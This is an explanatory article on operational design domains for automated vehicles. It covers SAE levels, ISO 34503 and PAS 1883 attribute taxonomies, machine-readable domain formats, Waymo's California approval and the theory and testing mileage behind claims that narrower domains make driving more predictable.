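# Operational design domains for autonomous vehicles: how limiting the driving environment makes automated driving more predictable

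## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD, or simply domain) is the set of conditions in which engineers design an automated driving system to work, including the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic. Some domains are much narrower than others. A car might drive itself only on dry, divided motorways in daylight, where the traffic around it all moves in one direction, nobody should be on foot, and the signs come in a few standard shapes. A car that drives itself on any city street has to handle cyclists, vans unloading in the lane, children, roadworks, handwritten notices and a traffic light behind a tree. An engineer could list nearly everything the motorway car will meet, but could not do so for the city car.

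Existing products include some with narrow domains and some with wide ones. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot worked until recently only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Waymo's driverless taxis, the example of a highly automated car in Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026), work in ordinary city traffic, though they too have limits. A city vehicle's domain can still be narrower than a motorway system's in some respects. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car industry standards association, compares a motorway system that needs four divided lanes and a dry road with slow shuttles that run among pedestrians and cyclists. The shuttle's domain includes more kinds of road user, but is limited to low speed and a fixed route to compensate.

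### The SAE definition

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, a document first published in 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines an operational design domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of such a system, "is specifically designed to function". It also mentions restrictions of environment, place and time of day, and the "requisite presence or absence" of particular traffic or road features. This list of restrictions is open-ended. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, makes this clearer by keeping the first clause as the definition and moving the restrictions to a note.

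Each feature of a car has exactly one domain, and two features of the same car, such as parking and motorway driving, may have domains with nothing in common. A domain can include many variables, and all of them have to be within their limits at once. If a domain is dry motorways by day, a dry motorway at night is outside it, and so is a flooded motorway. Some of SAE International's examples are very narrow. One is a vehicle that stays inside a military base and drives only in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a lorry that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by one prescribed route and only by day.

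An operational design domain records the conditions a system was designed to handle, which may differ from those it has been shown to handle. SAE International acknowledges a similar limit to its levels of automation. Manufacturers assign the level, and no complete set of tests exists to verify it.

### The driving task and the levels

An operational design domain is separate from the driving task a system performs inside it. SAE International divides that task into steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include deciding where to go and when to set out. Operators use those decisions to keep a car within its domain, so they do much of that work before the car starts driving.

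The levels divide the driving task between human and machine. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed but can detect only some of what happens on the road, so the human driver watches throughout and remains responsible. The 2021 edition's term for this is partial driving automation. In everyday usage people call it driver assistance, but in the standard that term applies only to Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed but not both. At Level 3 the system does the whole task within its domain. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system issues a request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after that. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, because the system can bring the vehicle to safety without help. A Level 5 system would do the same without being limited to a domain, driving anywhere in its region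 of the world in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS).

The newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) labels both Level 3 and Level 4 as automated driving "under defined conditions". The two levels differ in whether a human has to drive when something goes wrong. SAE International describes all Level 3 and 4 features as designed to monitor the limits of their operational design domain and to prevent operation outside it. It makes no such claim for Level 2 features, for which the driver has that responsibility. The edition also notes that it is not a safety standard.

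Bringing the vehicle to safety means reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, drive back to its depot, or stop in its lane. These outcomes are not equally safe, and a legal commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the term "minimal risk condition" as ambiguous.

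A car may need to stop in this way because a part fails or because of an ODD exit, the moment when actual conditions stop matching the domain. This can happen when fog comes down or snow covers the lane lines. SAE International accepts that a system may then drive outside its domain for a while to reach a stopping place. Although its makers promise least about its performance there, a Level 4 system therefore needs some competence outside its domain.

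A high level of driving automation does not mean that the driving task is difficult. SAE International points out that Level 4 vehicles have carried airport passengers for decades on enclosed courses, where barriers keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 car that could drive on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather would be a greater technical achievement.

### Why a learned system needs stated limits

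Automated cars rely heavily on learned perception models, software that engineers train on large numbers of example images or other sensor readings until it labels pedestrians, lanes and signs correctly. Nobody can predict how such a model will label every new image by inspecting its internals. Engineers therefore test it on a sample and count the errors, but the resulting error rate applies only to conditions like those in the sample.

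Suppose a model misses 20 pedestrians in 10,000 daylight test images, each showing one pedestrian, for a miss rate of 0.2 per cent. This result is no evidence of how the model performs at night, and it may be poor evidence of how it performs throughout the day. If 100 of the images have the sun low in front of the camera, and 10 of the misses are in those images, the model misses one pedestrian in ten in low sun and about one in a thousand otherwise. A domain description that specifies only "daylight" doesn't distinguish between these conditions.

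In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins uses cameras in bright, low sunlight as an example of a limit that belongs in the description of an operational design domain. Another of his examples is a wet or icy road, which changes stopping distances however well the cameras work. He adds that engineers can check whether their training and test sets cover each condition in the domain. A condition that is missing from the description may well be missing from the tests too.

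Hawkins asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe inside its domain, that it detects when the conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show that the vehicle is safe inside the domain, they may have to restrict the domain further. *Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study of how to define the setting for automated driving, states that nobody can guarantee the system's behaviour to any level of safety outside the domain. Learned models run into a problem there called distribution shift, which researchers have developed a body of theory about.

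### Choosing conditions and altering them

Engineers call everything that the sensors could present to the software the input space. There are two quite different ways to make it smaller.

An operator can avoid difficult conditions by restricting where and when the car drives. For example, the operator can keep it inside a geofence (a boundary on a map that it may not cross), run it only by day, or leave it in the depot when snow is forecast. Alternatively, someone can make the same roads easier to drive by repainting lane lines, putting up clearer signs, removing distracting advertisements, reserving a lane, or building a fence.

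An operator can largely choose the driving environment itself, without any construction, but the car then cannot make trips outside that environment. S&P Global reports that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot, which cost €6,000 to €7,000, regularly switched themselves off and failed to meet customers' expectations. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only at speeds up to around 40 mph, which made it useful mainly in slow traffic, according to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*. BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from two of its models, even after raising the system's speed limit in Germany to 95 km/h. High costs and slow regulation contributed, but a narrow domain is hard to sell to private buyers.

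Restricting where and when a car drives also avoids only the hazards that the operator can anticipate. A geofence always keeps a car off a dangerous hill, but it doesn't help when a water main bursts on a permitted street. A rule against driving in rain depends on the accuracy of the forecast or the rain sensor.

Altering the road, for example by adding a fence, can remove a hazard outright without depending on a forecast, but the carmaker rarely owns the road. Paint also wears off, lorries knock signs askew, and somebody has to pay for the upkeep. In practice, carmakers combine restricting where and when the car drives itself with relying on alterations to the road. One of SAE International's sample domains is a motorway with slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no roadworks. The maker of that feature chooses the motorway but relies on the highway authority for the markings.

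### Where signs and clutter come in

An operational design domain covers more than a geofence and the weather, though people tend to think of it that way. Koopman and Fratrik's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) lists what this view leaves out, starting with the example of Canton Avenue, unofficially the steepest street in the world. The top half is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down the street, sometimes backwards. It is less than four miles from the centre of Pittsburgh, so a geofence drawn as a generous circle around the city centre would include it.

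Koopman and Fratrik place signs under infrastructure. They list "augmented signage" with beacons and lane markings as an aid to navigation, and right-of-way signs with traffic lights. They place clutter under environment and weather, as a type of sensor noise, along with glare, electromagnetic interference and vibration. For a camera, clutter is the objects, text and markings in view, such as a red octagon in a shop window, that do not matter for driving but can hide or be mistaken for things that do.

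This classification affects what a domain can specify. Authorities can supply infrastructure, so a domain can require it, for example by allowing automated driving only on roads with lane markings. Noise is a matter of degree, so a domain can at best set an upper limit on it. Such a limit is easy to set for rain, which is measured in millimetres per hour. The right unit for clutter is much less obvious, and without one, clutter makes a poor ODD attribute (a single testable item in a domain description).

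The rest of the list includes blue stop signs in other countries, how up to date the map is, and how often the car should expect toll booths and police stops, which are rare but still in scope. Hawkins reviews the list alongside several longer schemes and cautions that none of them is guaranteed to be complete. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, sets requirements for writing such a description. Permits from regulators can turn some of the description's limits into law.

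### Declared domain, capability and present conditions

People use "the ODD" to mean several different things, and confusing them can be harmful. The declared domain is the set of conditions the manufacturer has specified in writing. Capability is the set of conditions the system can actually handle. Present conditions are those the vehicle is driving in now.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives each attribute a range of possible values and defines an operational domain as a set of combinations of those values. The "current operational domain" is the combination that holds at the vehicle's present time and coordinates. One can then write the declared domain as a set *D*, capability as another set *K*, and present conditions as a point *c*, which moves as the car drives and the weather changes. Software can check whether *c*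 is in *D* during the drive, provided the sensors measure *c* correctly. It can't check whether *c* is in *K* in the same way, because testing only samples *K* and nobody has a full description of it.

Suppose the maker declares a limit of 5 mm of rain an hour. If the system can actually cope with up to 8 mm and 6 mm is falling, the car gives up a trip it could have finished, which is a nuisance. But if the system begins to miss pedestrians at 3 mm and 4 mm is falling, the car keeps driving in conditions it cannot handle, even though it is within every declared limit. Even a perfect check against the declared limit cannot catch this.

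The obvious remedy is to derive the declared domain from what the system can do. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does this for vehicles that a person drives remotely. However, SAE International notes in a footnote that a domain may also reflect business considerations, such as revenue and risk management. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a map whether a small geofence reflects limited capability or legal caution.

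The edge of a domain is also less sharp than the notation suggests. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the feature relies on its digital map or follows the vehicle ahead until they return. When they later fade for longer, it issues a request for the human to take over. The short gap does not necessarily count as an ODD exit, because the system determines when a change in conditions calls for a fallback. This rule is practical because a car that stopped at every worn patch of paint would be useless and probably dangerous. However, it also means that the system sets part of its own boundary using sensors that bad conditions impair.

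The reason for limiting the domain is that a system that meets fewer kinds of situations and objects should behave more predictably, meaning that its errors on the road will be similar in kind and number to its errors in testing. But even a dry motorway in daylight has other drivers, debris and the occasional pedestrian who should not be there. This raises the questions of how far narrowing the inputs makes the system's behaviour predictable, and what happens to that predictability when the environment does not stay narrow.

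## How the limits are written down and enforced

An operational design domain starts as a written description, which engineers and operators then have to turn into limits on a moving car. The description helps them only if each item in it is measurable. For example, "less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour" is better than "good weather", which nobody can measure, although even the rainfall limit leaves room for argument.

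### The standard list of conditions

ISO 34503, the international standard from 2023, gives developers a hierarchy of conditions to choose from, sorted into three groups. Scenery elements are things with a fixed position, such as roads, junctions, signs and traffic lights. A movable bridge counts as scenery because it stays in one place, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the automated vehicle itself.

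Each group contains more specific attributes. Lane markings, for example, can be clear, blurred, temporary or absent. Signs can be regulatory, warning or informative, fixed or movable, and permanent or temporary. Some show a constant message and others a variable one, like the electronic speed limits above a motorway. A developer may also record the language of a sign. The standard's only provision on the condition of signs is that stakeholders may define quality themselves. A developer could therefore comply by requiring signs that a camera can read from 100 metres, or by requiring only that the signs exist.

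Under the standard's default rules, leaving out detail widens the domain a developer commits to. If the developer lists a broad attribute without further detail, the domain includes everything under it. "Rain" then means all rain, including cloudbursts, so the developer of a system that can handle only light rain has to say so. Likewise, if the developer names a zone, the domain includes everything inside it except what the developer explicitly excludes.

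Developers also have to supply an objective measure for every attribute, which can be awkward. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) is the first edition of PAS 1883, a British specification that fed into the ISO standard. It requires rainfall in millimetres per hour, together with the period and area over which it was averaged. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a car may drive through a burst much heavier than the figure from the nearest gauge. For snow, the specification uses visibility instead, which is more than 1 km in light snow and less than 500 metres in heavy snow. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. A developer can also specify the height and direction of the sun to exclude low sun, which "daytime" alone would allow.

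BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) explains that PAS 1883 is now a guide to using the ISO standard. BSI removed the content that the ISO standard had replaced and added examples and more detail on the grammar of a description. The new edition also extends the attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, according to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*.

### A small domain written out

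Take an imaginary driverless shuttle on a 3 km loop through a business park. Its domain might look like this:

| Attribute | Limit | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | The mapped loop and the depot, but not the delivery yard | Compare the shuttle's position with the map |
| Speed | Up to 30 km/h, or 20 km/h in rain | Speed and rain sensors |
| Lane markings | Clear on both sides, with no worn gap longer than 10 m | Monthly survey, and a camera check on every lap |
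| Stop signs | Four, all fixed, each in plain view from 40 m away | Weekly inspection from the lane |
| Temporary signs | None | Daily report from the site manager |
| Sign-like clutter | No other red octagon visible from the lane | Survey before opening and after any new poster or shopfront |
| Rain | Less than 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Gauge at the depot |
| Light | More than 2,000 lux, with the sun at least 10° above the horizon | Light meter and clock |
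| Road users | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians | Site access rules |

The rain and lux figures match Khastgir's bands for light rain and daytime, and the rest are invented. The 40 metres for stop signs is based on the shuttle's speed. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 8.3 metres a second, so if it takes one second to react and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs about 26 metres to stop, which leaves 14 metres to spare.

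The clutter row is an addition. Khastgir's taxonomy has entries for buildings, street furniture and vegetation, but none for advertisements or other objects that a camera could mistake for a sign. The ISO standard allows extra attributes if the developer justifies them and can measure them. Counting red octagons is a crude measure of clutter, but a surveyor can do it. The count covers only stationary clutter, so it would miss a van with a stop sign painted on its back doors that drove onto the loop after the survey.

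The limit in the speed row depends on the rain row, and tables can handle such dependencies poorly. Khastgir points out that a checklist can miss them and offers sentences as an alternative, such as a rule that allows driving on motorways except in rainfall.

Khastgir also gives the domain of a real trial, the Capri project at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicle shared its space with pedestrians and cyclists, and ran in wind of up to 15 m/s, rain of up to 10 mm/h and light or moderate snow. The entries for signs and lane markings are "not applicable". The operators could leave sign reading out of the domain because the vehicle stayed off ordinary roads, but they had to accept people walking in front of it.

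### Descriptions that software can read

A company with thousands of test scenarios needs software to sort them, so ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD standard in April 2025. Engineers can write a domain in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet, or in a language for describing test scenarios, and can translate between the three. They define the domain with rules that include or exclude particular conditions. Software can then check whether a simulated scenario or a recorded drive falls inside the domain, and which parts of the domain the tests have missed.

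Such a format needs a rule for conditions that the description doesn't mention. A permissive description includes everything the author doesn't exclude, while a restrictive one includes only what the author lists. If somebody rides a horse onto the shuttle's loop, a permissive domain includes the horse, and the developer is responsible for how the shuttle reacts. A restrictive domain excludes it, so the shuttle should stop its service, which requires it to recognize that the horse is not on the list. In its earlier concept paper, ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. It therefore treats a description as complete once the author has marked every listed attribute as inside or outside the domain, even though the list itself may have gaps.

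In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach with Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. They turned the ISO hierarchy into a template with built-in limits. Lane width has to be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and lane markings have four true-or-false fields for clear, blurred, absent and temporary. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever fills in the template has to choose one. The template caps speed limits at 30, and when the researchers entered 31, the software reported an error and produced no domain file.

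This kind of check catches slips and contradictions early, which is useful in a description with hundreds of entries. But it compares the description only with its template, so the software accepts an entry that sets "clear lane marking" to true for a road with no paint on it. Skoglund and colleagues leave checks during the drive to future work, and they warn that their template may contain errors or omissions.

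### Deriving the domain from data

Experts normally write the domain early in development, before they know much about how the system performs. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the other direction. They treat each recorded set of conditions as a point *xᵢ* in a space with one axis for each attribute. Every point gets a bell-shaped zone of influence:

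αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *xᵢ*)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*x* − *xᵢ*))

The value is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how fast it falls along each axis. A second formula combines the influence of all *N* points:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ɴ*(*x*))

If two recorded points each contribute 0.6 at a new condition, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new condition is inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-back data to set the threshold so that a further condition of the same kind falls outside at no more than a chosen rate, such as one time in ten. Engineers can also supply points that must stay outside. The algorithm then shrinks the nearby bells until the total at each of these points is low enough.

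Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew, but not on cars. With the one-in-ten setting, more than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the domain, but it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid conditions for one aircraft system and 46 per cent for the other, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the domain. They also compared it with a simpler method, which draws the tightest shape without dents around all the data. When they cut a region out of the domain, the simpler method wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points from that region, compared with 4 per cent for theirs. Supplying their method with forbidden points from the region reduced its figure to about half of one per cent.

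The method errs towards a domain that is too small, which is safer than one that is too large. Christensen and colleagues state that this doesn't establish that the domain is safe, because the result reflects where data are dense. If a fleet has often driven into low sun and often missed pedestrians there, its derived domain will include low sun unless somebody labels those drives as forbidden. The method also needs a number for every attribute, and sign clutter is hard to quantify.

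### From the description to the car

Operators can enforce many limits before a trip begins. A route planner treats the map as a network of road segments, so deleting a segment ensures that no planned route will use it. This works for a geofence, a steep street or a closure for roadworks, but someone must report the roadworks and the car must be able to determine its location. Deletions can also have side effects. For example, deleting the only road to the imaginary shuttle's depot would strand the shuttle.

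Time of day is easy to control, because the operator can refuse any trip that would end after dusk. Weather is harder to plan for. ISO 34503 allows either the vehicle or a dispatcher to compare current conditions with the domain. A change in weather does not always have to end the trip. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry conditions but only 40 km/h in rain, so it can stay within its domain by slowing down. A developer can also allow a condition for a limited time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that a passing shower does not stop the whole fleet.

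Software called a runtime monitor has to check other limits during the drive, by comparing current conditions with the ODD. It must detect an approaching ODD exit early enough for the car or driver to respond. A car at 95 km/h covers about 260 metres in ten seconds. If a Level 3 driver needs those ten seconds to take over, the monitor has to detect the end of the lane markings from at least that far away, or get its location from a map. The standard lists three responses: a request to the human, a reduced mode such as a lower speed, or a minimal risk condition. It sets no requirements for the monitoring and no basic test procedures for the attributes. Two cars with identical ODD descriptions can therefore differ widely in how reliably they detect an exit.

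Remote assistance gives a car an option between driving on and stopping. For example, the car might ask a person in a control room whether it may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van. In remote driving, by contrast, the person steers. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* applies the state's qualification and training requirements to both remote drivers and remote assistants. Remote help extends a domain more than it enforces it, because it lets a car continue in situations that its software could not resolve alone. It also depends on a working data link and enough staff, and an event that leaves every car in a city needing help at once could overload both.

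If these measures fail, the car has to stop. When an operator relies on stopping, cars will sometimes block a lane, so a domain that cars frequently leave will disrupt traffic.

### Waymo's approved domain in California

Waymo's driverless taxis show how broad a legally approved domain can be. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current version on 21 November 2025, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reproduces it. The description takes up about two pages and two maps. The domain includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at every speed limit and hour of the day, and in all rain and fog. The only weather exception is that Waymo will not, "at this time", run driverless cars when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

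The description contains no condition on signs, lane markings, roadworks or clutter. Under the ISO standard's default rules, including a whole area and all its roads would also include every faded line and misleading advertisement there. California's definition of an operational design domain, as quoted by Waymo, may help explain the omission. It lists geographic area, roadway type, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and "other domain constraints". Waymo's headings follow this list closely. A company could put signs under the last item, but the definition does not mention them.

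Even the snow limit would be hard to test, because Waymo doesn't specify a depth or area, or say how it measures "widespread". The exception also barely restricts the company in San Francisco, Los Angeles or San Diego, where snow hardly ever settles.

Waymo sets tighter limits itself. Under the description, the company can change the operating parameters of some or all of its cars at any time, including where they drive, for particular hours, road features or weather. The description gives no values for these parameters and does not commit Waymo to announcing changes, so an outsider can learn the outermost limits of the service from it but not the limits in force today. In its recall filings, Waymo calls the tighter limits the approved scope of operation, and a later section describes how the company changed them after incidents.

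This flexibility is justified, because an operator that needed a permit amendment before pulling its cars off a flooding street would act too late. But it means that the approved domain restricts where the cars drive and does little to restrict the conditions they meet there. If the cars behave predictably inside that area, it must be mostly because of the company's testing and its private limits. Waymo says that its technology transfers well to new environments, but that it completes a validation process before removing the driver in any new area.

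### A narrow motorway domain and the UN rules

The domain of Drive Pilot, the Level 3 motorway system that Mercedes-Benz is now moving away from, excludes most of the junctions, pedestrians and irregular signs that Waymo's includes. It also excludes most of the trips a buyer might want to make.

Some of these limits come from international law. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems of this kind, restricts them to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version capped their speed at 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the cap to 130 km/h. A manufacturer cannot relax these limits, but it can choose stricter ones, as Mercedes-Benz did with Drive Pilot's top speed of 95 km/h.

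The UN's vehicle regulators have also been preparing a general regulation for automated driving systems, which they aimed to adopt by the middle of 2026. Because it has to cover both motorway cars and city taxis, it can hardly prescribe one type of road. The drafts rely more on each manufacturer to describe its own domain and to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe there. This would make the quality of the written description matter more than under Regulation 157.

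### Who may change a domain

In California, a manufacturer states its domain in its permit application, and the DMV has to be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company can later narrow its operations, and return to the approved limits, without the DMV's approval. To expand the area, it has to submit an amended application and wait for approval. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets out this procedure.

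A company that wants to charge fares also needs approval from the Public Utilities Commission. The commission reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders identify their car and how staff respond to emergencies, rather than how well the car drives. Waymo's latest expansion, which includes parts of San Diego and Sacramento, received DMV approval in November 2025 and commission approval almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026. When Waymo first applied to charge for driverless rides, in December 2022, its domain was San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County. The area has since grown in three steps, the latest of which changed only the maps, not the description of roads, speeds and weather.

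Members of the public get 20 days to respond to such a filing, but they have little power to stop it. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as an example. It also argued that cities should have a say in whether driverless services operate there. The commission's staff rejected the protest as outside the scope of the review, referring road safety questions to the DMV and local control to a separate rule-making process. According to Waymo's reply to the protest, the commission had declined in an earlier decision to give cities a veto because it would create a patchwork of local rules. The transit agency has no formal way to exclude from the domain the junctions where it knows a stopped car would be a serious problem.

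During an emergency such as a fire or a police operation, local officials in California can now send companies an electronic message that marks an area as closed. The DMV adopted the revised regulations on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. A company has two minutes from the message to direct its fleet out of the area, according to the DMV's announcement in Sierra Daily News' *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. Companies whose cars violate the restriction risk limits on their permits or suspension.

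The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, and a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to get out. Some commenters on the draft complained that the rule went further than the state law behind it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department amended the definition of an "avoidance area" to match the law, under which a manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. Legal commentary from Inside Global Tech says federal law might override some of the new design requirements, such as the two-way voice link for emergency crews, but does not say this about the closures.

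The revised regulations also let the DMV shrink a domain after approval. When public safety requires it, the department can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit. These are mostly the same broad categories that companies use in their applications, so a regulator who wanted to keep cars away from streets with missing stop signs would have to list those locations, and someone would have to keep the list up to date.

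## What theory says a narrower domain buys

The argument that a narrower domain makes a car more predictable has four steps:

1. A narrower domain contains fewer kinds of situation.
2. Engineers can therefore train and test the system on a sample that resembles nearly everything it will meet.
3. If the sample resembles the road, the system will make errors on the road about as often as it did in testing.
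4. The car stays inside its domain.

There is good mathematical support for the claim that similar conditions lead to similar error rates, but less for the idea that a short list of limits captures the differences that matter. The benefit of a narrower domain also depends heavily on the car staying inside it, because even brief periods outside can cancel most of the gain.

### Counting combinations

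Suppose a domain has ten attributes, such as rainfall, light, road type and the state of the lane markings, and each attribute has four possible values. That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the developer fixes three attributes, for example by allowing only dry, daylight driving on motorways, 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations remain, which is 64 times fewer. A million miles of test driving, spread evenly, would then provide about 61 miles per combination instead of about one.

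Counting every combination of conditions equally exaggerates the gain from narrowing the domain, partly because many combinations in the original domain hardly ever occur. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) models the surroundings of automated trains and notes that skiers are unlikely in hot, dry regions. He therefore gives each combination a probability.

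A bigger problem is that situations with the same combination of attributes can still differ. "Dry, daylight, motorway, clear markings, light traffic" describes an empty road, but also one with a mattress in the middle lane or a lorry ahead carrying traffic signs. Engineers could add attributes for mattresses and lorry loads, but the list would never be complete.

Software testers stop dividing cases into classes when any two cases in the same class are equally good at revealing a given error, a rule called the uniformity hypothesis. Wiesbrock adapts the rule to learned systems, proposing that engineers keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. He admits that this is hardly achievable with realistic resources, but still recommends dividing as finely as possible.

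The benefit of restricting an attribute depends on how much that attribute affects the system's errors. Excluding darkness probably removes many of a camera's mistakes. Excluding concrete road surfaces would also reduce the number of combinations of driving conditions, but might make almost no difference to safety.

Fixing an attribute also removes a source of error from test averages, because a system's average error rate depends on the mix of conditions in the test. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and 86 per cent if those numbers are reversed. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a representative test there would measure 90.7 per cent. The developer of a car that drives in all weather likewise needs to know what proportion of its miles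 will be in rain to interpret a test average. If the domain excludes rain, the developer does not need that figure.

### A limit on error when conditions change

Learning theory describes more precisely what happens when test conditions and road conditions differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier that engineers train in one setting and use in another. They call the settings the source and the target. For a car, the source might be a company's recorded drives and the target the streets it will serve. The classifier, *h*, answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a stop sign in an image. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is:

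εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

On the left, εₜ(*h*) is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong on the road, which nobody knows before launch. Engineers can estimate εₛ(*h*), the corresponding error on the recorded drives, by testing.

The quantity *d* measures how different the source and target settings are for a given family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and *d* is twice the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. If two classifiers agree on every daylight image but disagree on 20 per cent of night images, *d* between day and night is at least 0.4.

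The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve across the two settings. It is large when the settings call for conflicting answers. For example, a yellow line down the middle of the road in the United States is a permanent marking that separates opposing traffic, while yellow lines in Germany are temporary roadwork markings that override the white ones. A classifier that sees only the line cannot correctly judge in both countries whether it is temporary.

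Suppose a classifier has a test error of 1 per cent, *d* is 0.06 and λ is 0.5 per cent. Its error on the road is then at most 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5 per cent. The actual error may still be 1 per cent, since the formula gives only an upper bound.

Restricting a car to the conditions in its test data reduces *d*, and keeping it in one country can reduce λ. Neither step lowers the test error unless the excluded conditions were harder than average. The formula has no term for the width of the domain, so a company that tests and drives in all weather can also have a small *d*. The important factor is how well the test data match the conditions on the road, and a narrower domain makes a good match easier to achieve.

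Collecting data from the new setting is the main alternative. Ben-David and colleagues consider training that weights error on labelled target examples by α and error on source examples by 1 − α. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ *d* + λ), which approaches zero as α approaches 1. A company entering a new city could therefore label images from that city instead of avoiding its unfamiliar streets. But if it has few such images and weights them heavily, chance will strongly affect the result.

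A company can also estimate *d* roughly before it labels any images. It mixes images from the old and new cities and trains a classifier to tell which city each one came from. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the cities look much alike to models of that kind. If it sorts the images perfectly, the estimate reaches its maximum of 2. Even then, the difference may matter little for driving, because the classifier may be relying on number plates or the colour of the buses.

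The theorem applies only loosely to real cars because it covers yes-or-no classification of independent examples, whereas a car processes long runs of nearly identical video frames and also has to track objects and plan. The sampling term is also very large for flexible models because it depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With a VC dimension of one million and a million images from each setting, this term alone is about 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The formula is therefore useful for identifying which mismatches matter, but not for calculating a number to use in a safety case.

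### How much testing it takes

Engineers can use test driving to put an upper limit on a car's failure rate, although it takes a great many miles. If a car fails with probability *p* in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So after *n* miles without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

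*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles an automated fleet would have to drive to prove its safety. For human drivers in the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed for three kinds of proof, all at 95 per cent confidence.

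| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent, if that is similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

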